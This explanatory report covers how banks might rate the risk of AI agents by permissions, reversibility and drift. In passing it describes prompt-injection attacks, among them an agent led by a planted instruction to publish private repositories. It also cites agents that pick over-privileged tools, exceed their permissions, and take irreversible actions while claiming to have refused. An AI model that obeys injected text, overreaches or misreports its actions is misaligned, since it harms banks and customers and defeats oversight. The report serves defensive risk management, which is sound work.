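# Rating the risk of AI agents by permissions, reversibility and behavioural drift

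## How banks rate model risk, and what changes with AI agents

Banks use quantitative models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, what a derivative is worth, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Banks manage it by keeping a list of their models, having independent staff test them, and sorting them into a few tiers so that the models that could do the most damage get the closest testing.

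Many banks now also deploy AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as looking up an account, changing a record or sending money. A rating designed for models that produce estimates misses much of an agent's risk. Researchers and supervisors have therefore turned to other inputs: what the agent has permission to do, whether the bank can undo its actions, and how far its behaviour has moved from what the bank tested. All of these approaches still start from the older rating.

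### Models, inventories and validation

Most of the vocabulary comes from US bank supervisors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert judgement, but the output must be quantitative. A standard example is a model that estimates the chance that a mortgage applicant will default.

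Such a model can cause harm if it contains errors, from a bad formula to poor data, or if it is sound but someone uses it wrongly. For example, a bank that built its default model on salaried borrowers takes on model risk when it applies the model to the self-employed, even if every line of code is correct. The agencies wrote that model risk grows with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, breadth of use and potential impact. Rating schemes have drawn on those factors ever since.

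A bank's list of its models is called the inventory. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, suggested that an entry might include the model's version, owner, purpose, inputs, restrictions on use, any other models that feed it, its risk level, and the dates of past and planned tests. The handbook also reprinted a rule from the 2011 guidance that becomes useful with agents. If a variation of a model needs its own validation, the bank should enter it as a separate model and cross-reference it to the others.

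Validation means checking that a model performs as expected, and the people who do it generally neither built the model nor use it. SR 11-7 divided it into three parts. For the mortgage model, a review of conceptual soundness would examine why the builders chose income and loan size as predictors, and whether the data support that choice. Ongoing monitoring would check that staff still use the model as intended and that the borrowers and products it covers have not changed. Outcomes analysis would compare predicted defaults with actual ones, usually over a period the builders left out of their data. All three parts rely on what supervisors call effective challenge, criticism from people with the competence and standing to get a model changed.

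### How a model gets its tier

A large bank may have several hundred or even thousands of models, and it cannot test them all to the same standard. *Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, describes a bank that tried, and whose validation staff fell so far behind that the delays held up the business. To cut the workload, the bank then excluded every non-statistical model from its framework, and it got into trouble with supervisors over judgement-based models it used for stress tests and against money laundering. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian were consultants and former supervisors writing while SR 11-7 was in force. Their account draws on what they saw at clients, so it describes common practices but does not measure how widespread they were.

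A traditional rating begins with materiality, or how much depends on the model. Materiality depends on size, such as the value of the loans the model covers or the number of customers it affects, and on how the bank uses the model. Most banks put a model that picks addresses for a marketing letter near the bottom, and many put one that feeds regulatory reports or the balance sheet at the top. The mortgage default model would score high on size if the bank lends heavily against houses, and its materiality would be higher still if the same estimates feed the bank's capital calculations.

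The next factor is complexity. A model can go wrong in more ways if it has many input variables, uses an unfamiliar algorithm or depends on other models. Uncertainty is related, but even a simple model can be highly uncertain. A default model with four inputs is easy to understand but may be unreliable if the bank has only two years of data on a new type of loan. Kiritz and colleagues capture some of this uncertainty by asking how much experience the firm has with the product and the modelling method. In its 2021 handbook, the OCC told examiners to check whether risk ratings for AI models also considered explainability, meaning how well bank staff can understand how the system reaches its results.

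Many banks then combine these factors as they would for a loan, where they weigh the probability of default against the loss if the borrower defaults. They use complexity and uncertainty to judge how likely the model is to fail, and materiality to judge how much a failure would cost.

The usual instrument is a scorecard. In the sample that Kiritz and colleagues work through, the maximum before adjustments is 100 points, and an "operational" factor carries 10 of them. Half of that factor depends on whether the model runs on a user's own desktop (1) or in an application that the IT department controls (0). The other half depends on the number of users, in four bands. A desktop model in the second band gets

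(1 × 50% + 2/4 × 50%) × 10% = 7.5%,

or 7.5 points. The bank scores the other factors in the same way and adds them up. A total of 80 puts the model in tier 1, here the highest-risk tier, and 50 puts it in tier 2. (Other schemes number their tiers in the opposite direction.) One model in the sample scores 59 and still lands in the highest-risk tier, because the bank uses it for capital stress tests and an override applies. Another scores 33. The head of model risk adds 10 points on judgement, and at 43 it stays in the lowest-risk tier.

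A few banks use a decision tree instead. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce one whose first question is whether the model measures risk, price or value. A model that measures none of these goes straight to the lowest-risk tier. For the others, the next question is whether the bank uses them for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting, and a dollar threshold decides the remaining cases.

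Both tools rate a model's risk only relative to the same bank's other models. The bank sets the weights and thresholds largely by judgement and adjusts them until the models are spread sensibly across the tiers. By one rule of thumb, a tier is too narrow if it holds less than about 10% of the inventory, and a higher-risk tier is too broad if it holds more than about 30–40%. A model rated "highest-risk" at a small regional bank may therefore be one that a global bank would consider minor.

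A model's tier determines how closely validators examine its documentation and data, which tests they run (back-testing, comparison with a rival model, sensitivity to changed inputs) and how often they revalidate it. IBM gives the example of a full revalidation every two years for a high-risk model and longer gaps for low-risk ones. Under SR 11-7, banks were also expected to review every model at least once a year. In this lighter review, they checked whether the model still worked as intended and whether the existing validation was enough.

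### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after. If the mortgage model's errors could cost a bank $10 million, that is the inherent risk. If a loan officer reviews each case and would catch most of the errors, the residual risk is the possible loss from those the officer would miss.

Most tiering schemes rate inherent risk, which is the risk before controls, because counting controls would make the ratings unstable. A neglected model would land in the highest-risk tier and receive close oversight. That oversight would earn it a lower-risk tier at its next review, and it would then lose the oversight. Kiritz and colleagues add that, if ratings counted controls, a bank could not compare a model it has tested with one it has not, because nobody knows what problems the untested one has. They also stress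 that risk depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself, so the same formula can pose little risk in a budget forecast and serious risk in a capital report.

The term "inherent risk" has since acquired a second meaning. In their 2026 guidance, US supervisors use it for features of the model itself, such as its assumptions, complexity and input quality, and they treat materiality separately. Below, inherent risk means risk before controls.

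### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued it to national banks through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the 2021 handbook.

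The guidance is lighter than before. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. Banks no longer have to review each model at least once a year, and the frequency now depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it and watch for changes that would make it material. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

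The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In a footnote to the definition, the agencies write that these models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "are not within the scope of this guidance."

The agencies still expect banks to govern their AI agents. In the next sentence of the footnote, they write that a bank's own risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for any tool that the document does not cover. The OCC had taken a similar position in its 2021 handbook, where it told examiners that the management of an AI system should match the risk of the function it supports, whether or not the bank classed the system as a model. Since April 2026, however, banks have had no official method to borrow for rating an agent's risk.

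The exclusion leaves machine-learning models in scope if they are neither generative nor agentic. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that an ordinary credit model also stays in scope when an agent helps to test it, and only the agent is excluded.

When they issued the guidance, the agencies said they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by October all three were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves an agent's actions and how the bank could shut one down. The agencies declined to comment. If the report is right, supervisors are questioning banks about agents without having issued rules on them.

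### Three invented agents

The three agents below illustrate the difficulty. They and the bank that runs them are invented, and all three use the same language model.

| Invented agent | What it can do | Most money it can move in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Reads internal policies and writes drafts that an employee sends | None |
| Refund agent | Reads customer accounts and credits refunds of up to $200, at most 500 a day | $100,000 |
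| Payment agent | Sends instant payments of up to $10,000, at most 50 a day, and can edit payee records | $500,000 |

The last column is the cap on each transaction multiplied by the daily limit. It doesn't include later payments by other people that the payment agent could misdirect by wrongly editing a payee record.

### Why the old rating fits them badly

Under SR 11-7, model risk was the potential for harm from decisions based on model output. The 2026 wording is similar but covers only financial consequences. Both definitions imply that a model produces a number and something else, often a person, acts on it. The drafting agent roughly fits this description because its draft goes through an employee before reaching the customer, but the payment agent does not, because it has already sent the money by the time anyone looks at its output.

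The decision tree described above gives an absurd result for the payment agent. Because the agent does not measure risk, price or value, it goes to the lowest-risk tier without anyone checking the dollar threshold. A scorecard does somewhat better, because a sensible risk manager would find a way to enter half a million dollars a day under materiality. But the sample scorecard has no line for what a system can change, and its operational factor would give the most points to the agent with the most users, which at most banks would probably be the drafting agent.

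Complexity and uncertainty do not distinguish the three agents either, because all three use the same language model and score the same on any measure of its design. Ranking agents by complexity can even put them in the wrong order. The OCC made this point in a November 2026 framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) relays the framework's example that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

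In Kiritz and colleagues' experience, most banks give each model one tier that covers all its uses. For the shared language model, a bank would have to test the drafting agent as heavily as the payment agent, or test the payment agent too lightly. Some banks instead rate each pairing of a model with a use as a separate model. This suits agents much better and agrees with the old rule about giving variations their own inventory entries, but it misses changes in permissions that leave the use unchanged. If a bank raises the refund agent's cap from $200 to $2,000, the model, job and customers stay the same, but the most the agent can credit in a day rises from $100,000 to $1 million.

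The rating should therefore cover a deployed agent's whole configuration, meaning its model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and data sources. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on the oversight of agents, gives technical reasons for including all of these. An agent's actions depend on the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the software that coordinates its steps, as well as on the language model. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different sequences of actions. A validator who tests the mortgage model twice on the same applicant expects the same number, but the refund agent might issue a refund in one run and ask the customer a question in the next.

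This also makes the testing schedule less reliable. A tier that requires full revalidation every two years is based on the assumption that the system will change little in between. But an employee can rewrite an agent's prompt in an afternoon, and a vendor can change all three agents at once by updating the language model they share. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners advise banks to assess risk in aggregate where several models share assumptions, data or methods. The guidance does not cover agents, but if it did, this advice would clearly apply to three that use the same language model.

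Banks can keep much of their existing model-risk framework for agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps the familiar cycle of inventory, validation and monitoring as "the right skeleton" and changes what goes into each stage. Moody's, in *One inventory, one lifecycle*, also argues for extending the existing framework, saying that a separate one for AI creates blind spots wherever a system mixes statistical methods with machine learning. Moody's advises banks on such frameworks and so has an interest in the answer, but its argument is good. An inventory entry is as useful for the payment agent as for the mortgage model, but the inputs used to set the tier need replacing.

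When separating inherent from residual risk, it makes sense to treat a cap, such as the refund agent's $200 limit, as part of the agent's configuration, provided that the payment system enforces it. Taken literally, inherent risk ignores anything management has done to limit the harm, including caps. But an agent without any limits could do whatever the bank's systems allow, so all three agents would look equally dangerous. If the cap is only written in the prompt, the agent can exceed it, and the rating should use whatever amount the payment system would accept.

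The drafting agent has a lower inherent risk because it cannot send anything. The employee who reads each draft lowers only the residual risk, by an amount that depends on how carefully she reads. If the bank later lets the agent send its own drafts, it has a new configuration to rate, even though the language model and prompts are the same.

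## Measuring how much an agent is permitted to do

Permission breadth is the range of data, systems and actions that an agent can reach with its credentials and tools. A bank can measure most of it before the agent handles its first case, because the information is in the settings of systems the bank already runs. The bank lists the agent's tools and credentials, sorts the rights these grant, records the limits on each right, and then traces what the agent could reach indirectly.

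### Tools, rights and limits

Tools are the functions an agent can call, and credentials are the keys and tokens that authorise those calls. The inventory needs both, because a credential often allows far more than the agent's task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, so an inventory based on that task would miss the rest.

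The next step is to sort the rights into reading data, writing (which includes sending money), executing code or operating a browser, and granting access to others. Cloud providers already publish similar lists. Amazon's cloud service, for example, labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. The right to grant access deserves particular attention because an agent that has it may be able to expand its own permissions.

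Execution needs its own class because one such tool can perform many kinds of action. An agent that can operate a browser can do whatever its logins allow on any website it visits. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Download counts reflect what developers install, mostly for software work, so they are only a rough guide to what agents do, and a rougher one to what banks' agents do.

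For each right, the bank then records any limits on value, volume, time and customers, and which system enforces them. The refund agent has limits on value and volume but none on customers, so all 500 of its daily refunds could go to the same account. If the bank added a limit of one refund per customer per day, the daily total would stay at $100,000 but no customer could receive more than $200 a day. Without a limit on time, the payment agent could send all 50 of its daily payments within a few minutes in the middle of the night.

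Finally, the bank needs to find what the agent can do through other systems. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause the deployment to do, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. To trace this, the bank can identify which other systems or agents act on what the agent writes to each system, and add the actions they can take. It can then repeat the search for those systems and agents until it finds nothing new.

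This search could greatly change the answer for the payment agent. Suppose a separate system pays suppliers $3 million a day, using payee records that the agent can edit. By changing account numbers, the agent could misdirect that money as well as its own $500,000, for a total of $3.5 million in a day. If the supplier system automatically blocks payments to any changed account, the agent can't misdirect the extra $3 million. Having staff phone suppliers to confirm changes lowers only the residual risk.

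The search should also include other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking, at the design stage, how the permissions of a company's agents might combine across departments and security domains. One long-standing hazard is the confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents revive this hazard, because one party asks for the task, another chooses the action and a third holds the credentials. For instance, the drafting agent can't send money, but if the payment agent took instructions from its drafts, anyone who could influence a draft might influence a payment.

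### Granted, used and reachable permissions

Granted permissions are those the bank's settings give the agent, and used permissions are those recorded in its logs. Reachable permissions are the granted ones plus whatever the agent can bring about through other systems.

A bank can find permissions to reduce by comparing those it has granted an agent with those the agent uses. If the refund agent never credited more than $60 in three months of logs, the bank could lower the cap from $200 to $60, and the most the agent could credit in a day would fall from $100,000 to $30,000. This follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Until the bank lowers the cap, the agent's rating should reflect the $200 it can still credit.

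Security researchers were measuring this gap long before AI agents. *Ajar* (2026) traces the method to Stowaway, a 2011 tool that compared the permissions apps requested with the calls they made, and found that many apps had more permissions than they needed. The gap is also large in cloud computing. In a 2023 report, Microsoft found that the human and software accounts it analysed used 1% of their permissions, and that more than half of the accounts had access to everything.

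Microsoft also turned the gap into a score from 0 to 100, the Permission Creep Index. According to Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system*, the index combined an account's unused high-risk permissions, such as the right to delete data, with the number of resources the account could reach. Scores up to 33 were low, 34 to 67 medium, and 68 or more high.

Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* described the index as a measure of how much damage an account could cause, but it would measure this poorly for agents. The payment agent uses both of its permissions every day and reaches few systems, so it would probably score low even though it can send half a million dollars. A forgotten test agent with broad rights it never uses would score high. The index measures excess permissions, so it is much more useful for deciding what to remove than for judging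 how dangerous an agent is.

Microsoft set 1 November 2025 as the retirement date for the product built around the index. In December, it announced that it was also dropping the index from its other cloud security software. The replacement identifies role assignments that an account has not used for 90 days. A bank applying that test to agents would have to make exceptions for rare tasks, since a permission needed only at year-end would appear unused for most of the year.

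Past use of permissions is also a weaker guide to what an agent will do than to what an employee will do. An employee who hasn't used a permission for two years will probably continue not to use it, but an agent may suddenly use one because of prompt injection, which is text in its input that makes it follow instructions its operator did not give. The permissions an agent can reach therefore matter most for the rating.

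### The weighted tool complexity score

*Recursive Governance* turns the inventory into a number. Its weighted tool complexity score is

T = min(Σ w_s × n_s, T_max)

where s is a severity class, n_s is the number of the agent's tools in that class, and w_s is the weight of the class. The sum covers every tool registered to the agent, whether or not the agent calls it. T_max caps the result at 20, a value the paper chose for its simulation and says a real institution should calibrate.

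| Severity class | Weight | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries |
| Reads from an external service | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Writes, reversibly | 2.5 | Draft generation |
| Writes, irreversibly | 5.0 | Wire transfers, trade execution |

With one tool for each ability described earlier, the three invented agents score as follows.

| Invented agent | Calculation | T |
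|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Read policies 0.5 + write drafts 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Refund agent | Read accounts 0.5 + credit refunds 2.5 or 5.0 | 3.0 or 5.5 |
| Payment agent | Send payments 5.0 + edit payee records 2.5 | 7.5 |

The payment agent correctly gets the highest score. The refund agent's score depends on whether the bank counts a refund as reversible. If it does, an agent that can give away $100,000 a day scores the same as one that writes drafts. The formula also has no term for limits, so raising the refund cap from $200 to $2,000 would not change T.

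T also depends on how a programmer divides up the tools. If the payee software has separate tools for adding, changing and deleting a record, the payment agent's score rises from 7.5 to 12.5, even though it can't do anything new. A harmless agent with 15 internal read-only tools scores 7.5, the same as the payment agent.

The worst case for this score is an agent with one dangerous permission among many harmless ones. The paper's simulated inventory of 17 agents includes an indexing agent with 60 read-only tools. Its raw total is 30, which the cap reduces to 20. That is still the highest T in the inventory, above the 13 for an agent that executes trades. If someone gave the indexing agent a wire-transfer tool, its raw total would rise to 35 but its score would stay at 20, so the score would not reflect the agent's most dangerous permission.

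The paper's full scheme partly addresses this problem. It adds scores for impact and autonomy, and it gives tools so little weight that their number alone can't lift an agent out of the lowest-risk tier. The indexer is therefore in that tier. If it gained the power to wire money, though, it would stay there unless someone reassessed its impact and autonomy scores.

Steeper weights would help somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. *Recursive Governance* has no class for administering and might count it as an ordinary reversible write. But even with a weight of 9, one tool that can grant access scores lower than ten read-only tools. Reporting the agent's most severe permission separately, next to the total, is safer because adding read-only tools can't obscure it.

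### Permissions that are harmful only together

A sum also counts each permission separately. The payment agent can edit payee records and send payments, two duties that banks commonly split between employees so that nobody can redirect money alone. If the bank gave each permission to a different agent, the two agents would score 5.0 and 2.5. One agent with both permissions scores 7.5, which adds nothing for the danger of combining them.

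The best-known risky combination in agent security is access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent needed no unusual permission to do this.

Checking every combination of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. It is easier to label each tool with a few properties and look for forbidden sets of labels. Parkinson and colleagues do this with the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent may not, within one session, combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something.

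They also propose a warning that grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden set. If φ is the share of the set's properties that the agent already has, the cost of further access is multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three properties and 3 for an agent with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. An agent keeps a property for the rest of the session even after giving up the permission, because it may still hold the information it read. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a proposal and have not yet tested how well it works. They also warn that the cost is not an estimate of loss, so a bank should not read a multiplier of 3 as three times the risk.

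The refund agent would fail this test. It takes messages from customers, reads their accounts and credits refunds, so it has all three properties, even though each one seems reasonable for its job. The bank could split the work so that one agent reads the messages and passes only an account number and an amount to a second agent, which can issue the refund. A dishonest customer might still get a false amount through, but could no longer get instructions to the agent that issues refunds.

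Labels catch only the combinations someone has thought of. They also miss harm that builds up over many calls, each of which the bank permits. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and named "aggregation bounds", or limits on the combined effect of such calls, as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

### How over-permissioned deployed agents are

Most of the published figures come from surveys linked to companies that sell security software. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and only 22% said their organisations applied access frameworks to agents very consistently. The survey drew 228 online responses in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access-control software, paid for the survey and helped design it.

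Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports on research by the security vendor Cequence and the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates. The 33% in the title is hard to reconcile with another finding, that 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than necessary. Either many respondents were wrong about their own agents or they understood the questions differently. Either is a reason to treat such surveys with caution.

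In a survey by Teleport, another vendor, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, against 17% of those with least-privilege controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. This is a correlation, although the headline presents it as cause and effect, and organisations that control access tightly probably take other precautions too.

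Direct measurements are rarer. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent a new ability. One skill was supposed to track a user's working sessions and draw a chart, but its instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside recipient and collect network settings. To find such cases, Wu and colleagues generated tasks for each skill and counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task still succeeded after they removed it.

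This method flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, just under 10%, as over-privileged. The detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand. But half of those skills were over-privileged, a much higher share than in the public marketplaces, so false alarms may make up more of the 6,590 than the test suggests. The 10% is also not comparable with the 74% in the Cloud Security Alliance survey, because Wu and colleagues counted what skills did, while the survey covered access that agents might never use. Neither figure is specific to banks.

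### Why permissions are the steadiest input, and when they fail

Of the three inputs to an agent's rating, permissions depend least on the agent's behaviour, because other systems enforce them. A payment system with a $10,000 limit will reject a payment of $10,001 regardless of the agent's prompt or language model. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however sophisticated its reasoning. This protection should therefore hold as agents become more capable.

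Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that models did this more often after temporary failures, which are common in any large bank's systems.

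Permissions usually change because a person changes a setting, which leaves a record that can prompt a new rating. But people agree to changes too easily. One vendor, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. An agent that starts with narrow permissions can gain broad ones this way within weeks.

Outside enforcement also fails if the agent borrows an employee's credentials. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, which covers the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% use shared service accounts. If the payment agent ran under the login of a treasury manager who can send $1 million at a time, the payment system would apply her limit instead of the agent's $10,000. Borrowed logins also make the records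 unreliable, because a bank that can't tell its agent's actions from an employee's can't say which permissions the agent has used. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly make this distinction.

Misconfiguration can also make the inventory wrong. A bank might enforce the $200 refund cap in its customer-service software but forget that the agent can also reach the accounts system directly, where no cap applies. The inventory would then list a $200 limit that the agent could exceed.

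The software that enforces a limit can also have flaws. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) tested 6,137 servers that connect agents to tools and found authorization flaws in 2,846 (46.4%). In another 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

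A bank can find many of these faults by using the agent's own credentials to attempt transactions that should fail. If a refund of $201 goes through, the inventory is wrong and the agent needs a new rating.

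## Measuring whether an agent's actions can be undone

An agent's permissions limit how much harm it can do. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost the bank can undo the effects of an action, so how much of the harm lasts depends on it. The OCC counts reversibility among the factors in its tiers for AI systems, but it is harder to measure than permissions. A bank can look up an agent's payment limit in its settings, but recovering a mistaken payment may depend on whether the recipient is willing to return it.

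### Four degrees of recovery

An exact undo puts everything back as it was. If the drafting agent overwrites an earlier draft, an employee can restore the saved copy. A compensating action offsets the original event but leaves it in place. When a bank refunds a wrong charge, the customer has her money again, but both entries stay on her statement. In a partial recovery, the bank gets back some of the value. For example, it may recover wrong refunds from the customers who still have the money. Sometimes no recovery is possible. A bank can't make a stranger forget a customer's account details, and it may never get back a settled instant payment.

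Researchers use similar classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those whose effects can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible, such as a settled financial transaction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve types of action. It rates drafting for a person as fully reversible, placing a hold or blocking a card as partially reversible, and releasing a wire or executing a payment as irreversible.

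An exact undo is rarer than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for one. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. An audit log meets only the first condition. A wrong refund usually fails the third, because the customer can see and spend the money.

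*AtomicFaaS* (2026), a paper on cloud software, gives three ways in which compensation is weaker than an exact undo. Other systems can see an action's effect until the compensation runs, some effects have no compensation, and the resulting state is only equivalent to the original, with no guarantee that it is correct.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while *AtomicFaaS* counts it as irreversible. Either can be right, depending on what the email contains. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo sending a customer's account number to the wrong person.

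### Time, cost and consent

Many actions are reversible only for a while. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of what happens when AI agents operate phone apps, gives the example of messaging apps that let a user retract a message within two minutes. Other actions become harder to reverse in stages. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but afterwards she has to send the goods back. An undo window helps only if someone detects the error before the window closes. If the bank checks the refund agent's work once a week, a two-day window will have closed for most of the errors by the time the bank finds them.

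Some recoveries also need a third party to agree, and payment systems differ in this respect. On the two US instant networks, RTP and FedNow, a payment is final once it settles. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to return it. On ACH, the slower network that carries payroll and bills, the rules let the sender reverse a duplicate payment, or one with the wrong amount or recipient, within five banking days. The reversal can fail if the recipient has emptied the account, but the payment agent would still be less dangerous if it sent the same amounts by ACH.

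The refund agent is in a better position than either, because the bank holds the accounts it credits. The bank can usually take back a wrong refund without asking another bank, provided the money is still in the account.

Recovery also costs money. If the bank spends $15 of staff time on each of 500 wrong refunds, it should add that $7,500 to the amount it fails to recover. If retrieving a $200 refund would cost more than $200, the bank should treat the refund as lost, even if it is entitled to the money.

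### A simple measure of unrecovered loss

A bank can combine reversibility with the limits in its permission inventory:

unrecovered loss = value per action × actions per day × days to detection × share not recovered.

| Invented agent | Value per action | Actions per day | Share not recovered | Loss after one day | Loss after three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | $200 | 500 | 10% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
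| Payment agent | $10,000 | 50 | 90% | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |

The agents and their recovery shares are invented, but the contrast between the two agents is realistic given the rules above. The payment agent can move five times as much money in a day as the refund agent, but its unrecovered loss is 45 times as large. A bank would have to estimate its own recovery shares from past errors, separately for each type of payment.

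The formula assumes that every action is wrong and as large as the limits allow until someone stops the agent. This is reasonable for prompt injection or a bad update, which can affect every case at once, but it greatly overstates the loss from occasional mistakes.

It also assumes that the share not recovered stays the same over time, when it usually rises. Suppose the bank fails to recover 10% of wrong refunds that it catches within a day, 20% of those from the day before, and 40% of those from the day before that. After three days the loss is

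$100,000 × (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) = $70,000,

which is more than twice the $30,000 in the table.

Faster detection doesn't always reduce the loss. Without an hourly limit, the payment agent could finish its 50 payments before even an hourly check caught it. If the payment system limited the agent to five payments an hour and the bank detected errors within two hours, the agent could send only ten payments, and the unrecovered loss would fall to $90,000.

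Detection time depends partly on how carefully employees check the agent's work, and that checking is a control. To rate inherent risk, the bank could assume the same detection time for every agent, then use the actual times to rate residual risk.

Whatever figure it uses, the bank should use its own ledgers and logs to detect errors. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 language models recognise when they should not act, and found that some agents took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. A bank that relied on such an agent's report would not start looking for the error.

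### Cases that the formula handles badly

Reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result. When the payment agent edits a payee record, an employee can restore the old account number exactly. But if the correction comes a day late, the supplier system described earlier may already have sent $3 million to the wrong accounts. If 90% of that is also unrecovered, the bank loses $2.7 million on top of the $450,000 it loses through the agent itself. The bank should therefore rate an edit by what other systems could do with it before anyone corrects it.

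Information can leak in the same way. When an agent reads an account and then fetches a web page, the request for the page can carry what the agent has just read, even though reading changes nothing and fetching a page seems harmless. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that records what an agent has done in a session. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send information out as irreversible and requires a person's approval, unless the destination is on an approved list.

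They then applied the guard to recorded runs of agents built on one 2025 model. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could tie it to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have done so in 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. This is promising, but all 11 extra cases depend on treating web pages as a possible leak, and nobody knows whether people would have refused the requests. The guard also doesn't add up amounts, so it would not solve the aggregation problem that Surapani and colleagues describe.

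Correcting the ledger may also leave the customer worse off. If the refund agent credits $200 by mistake and the customer spends it on groceries, taking the money back a week later could overdraw her account and make her rent payment fail. The bank has recovered everything, so the formula gives a loss of zero. Similarly, unblocking a card doesn't help a traveller who couldn't pay for a hotel the night before. Alongside the dollar figure, a bank could record how many customers an agent can affect in a day. For the refund agent, this is up to 500.

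Whether an action can be undone often depends on its context. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then let someone else change it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when both were on the same line, the method stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

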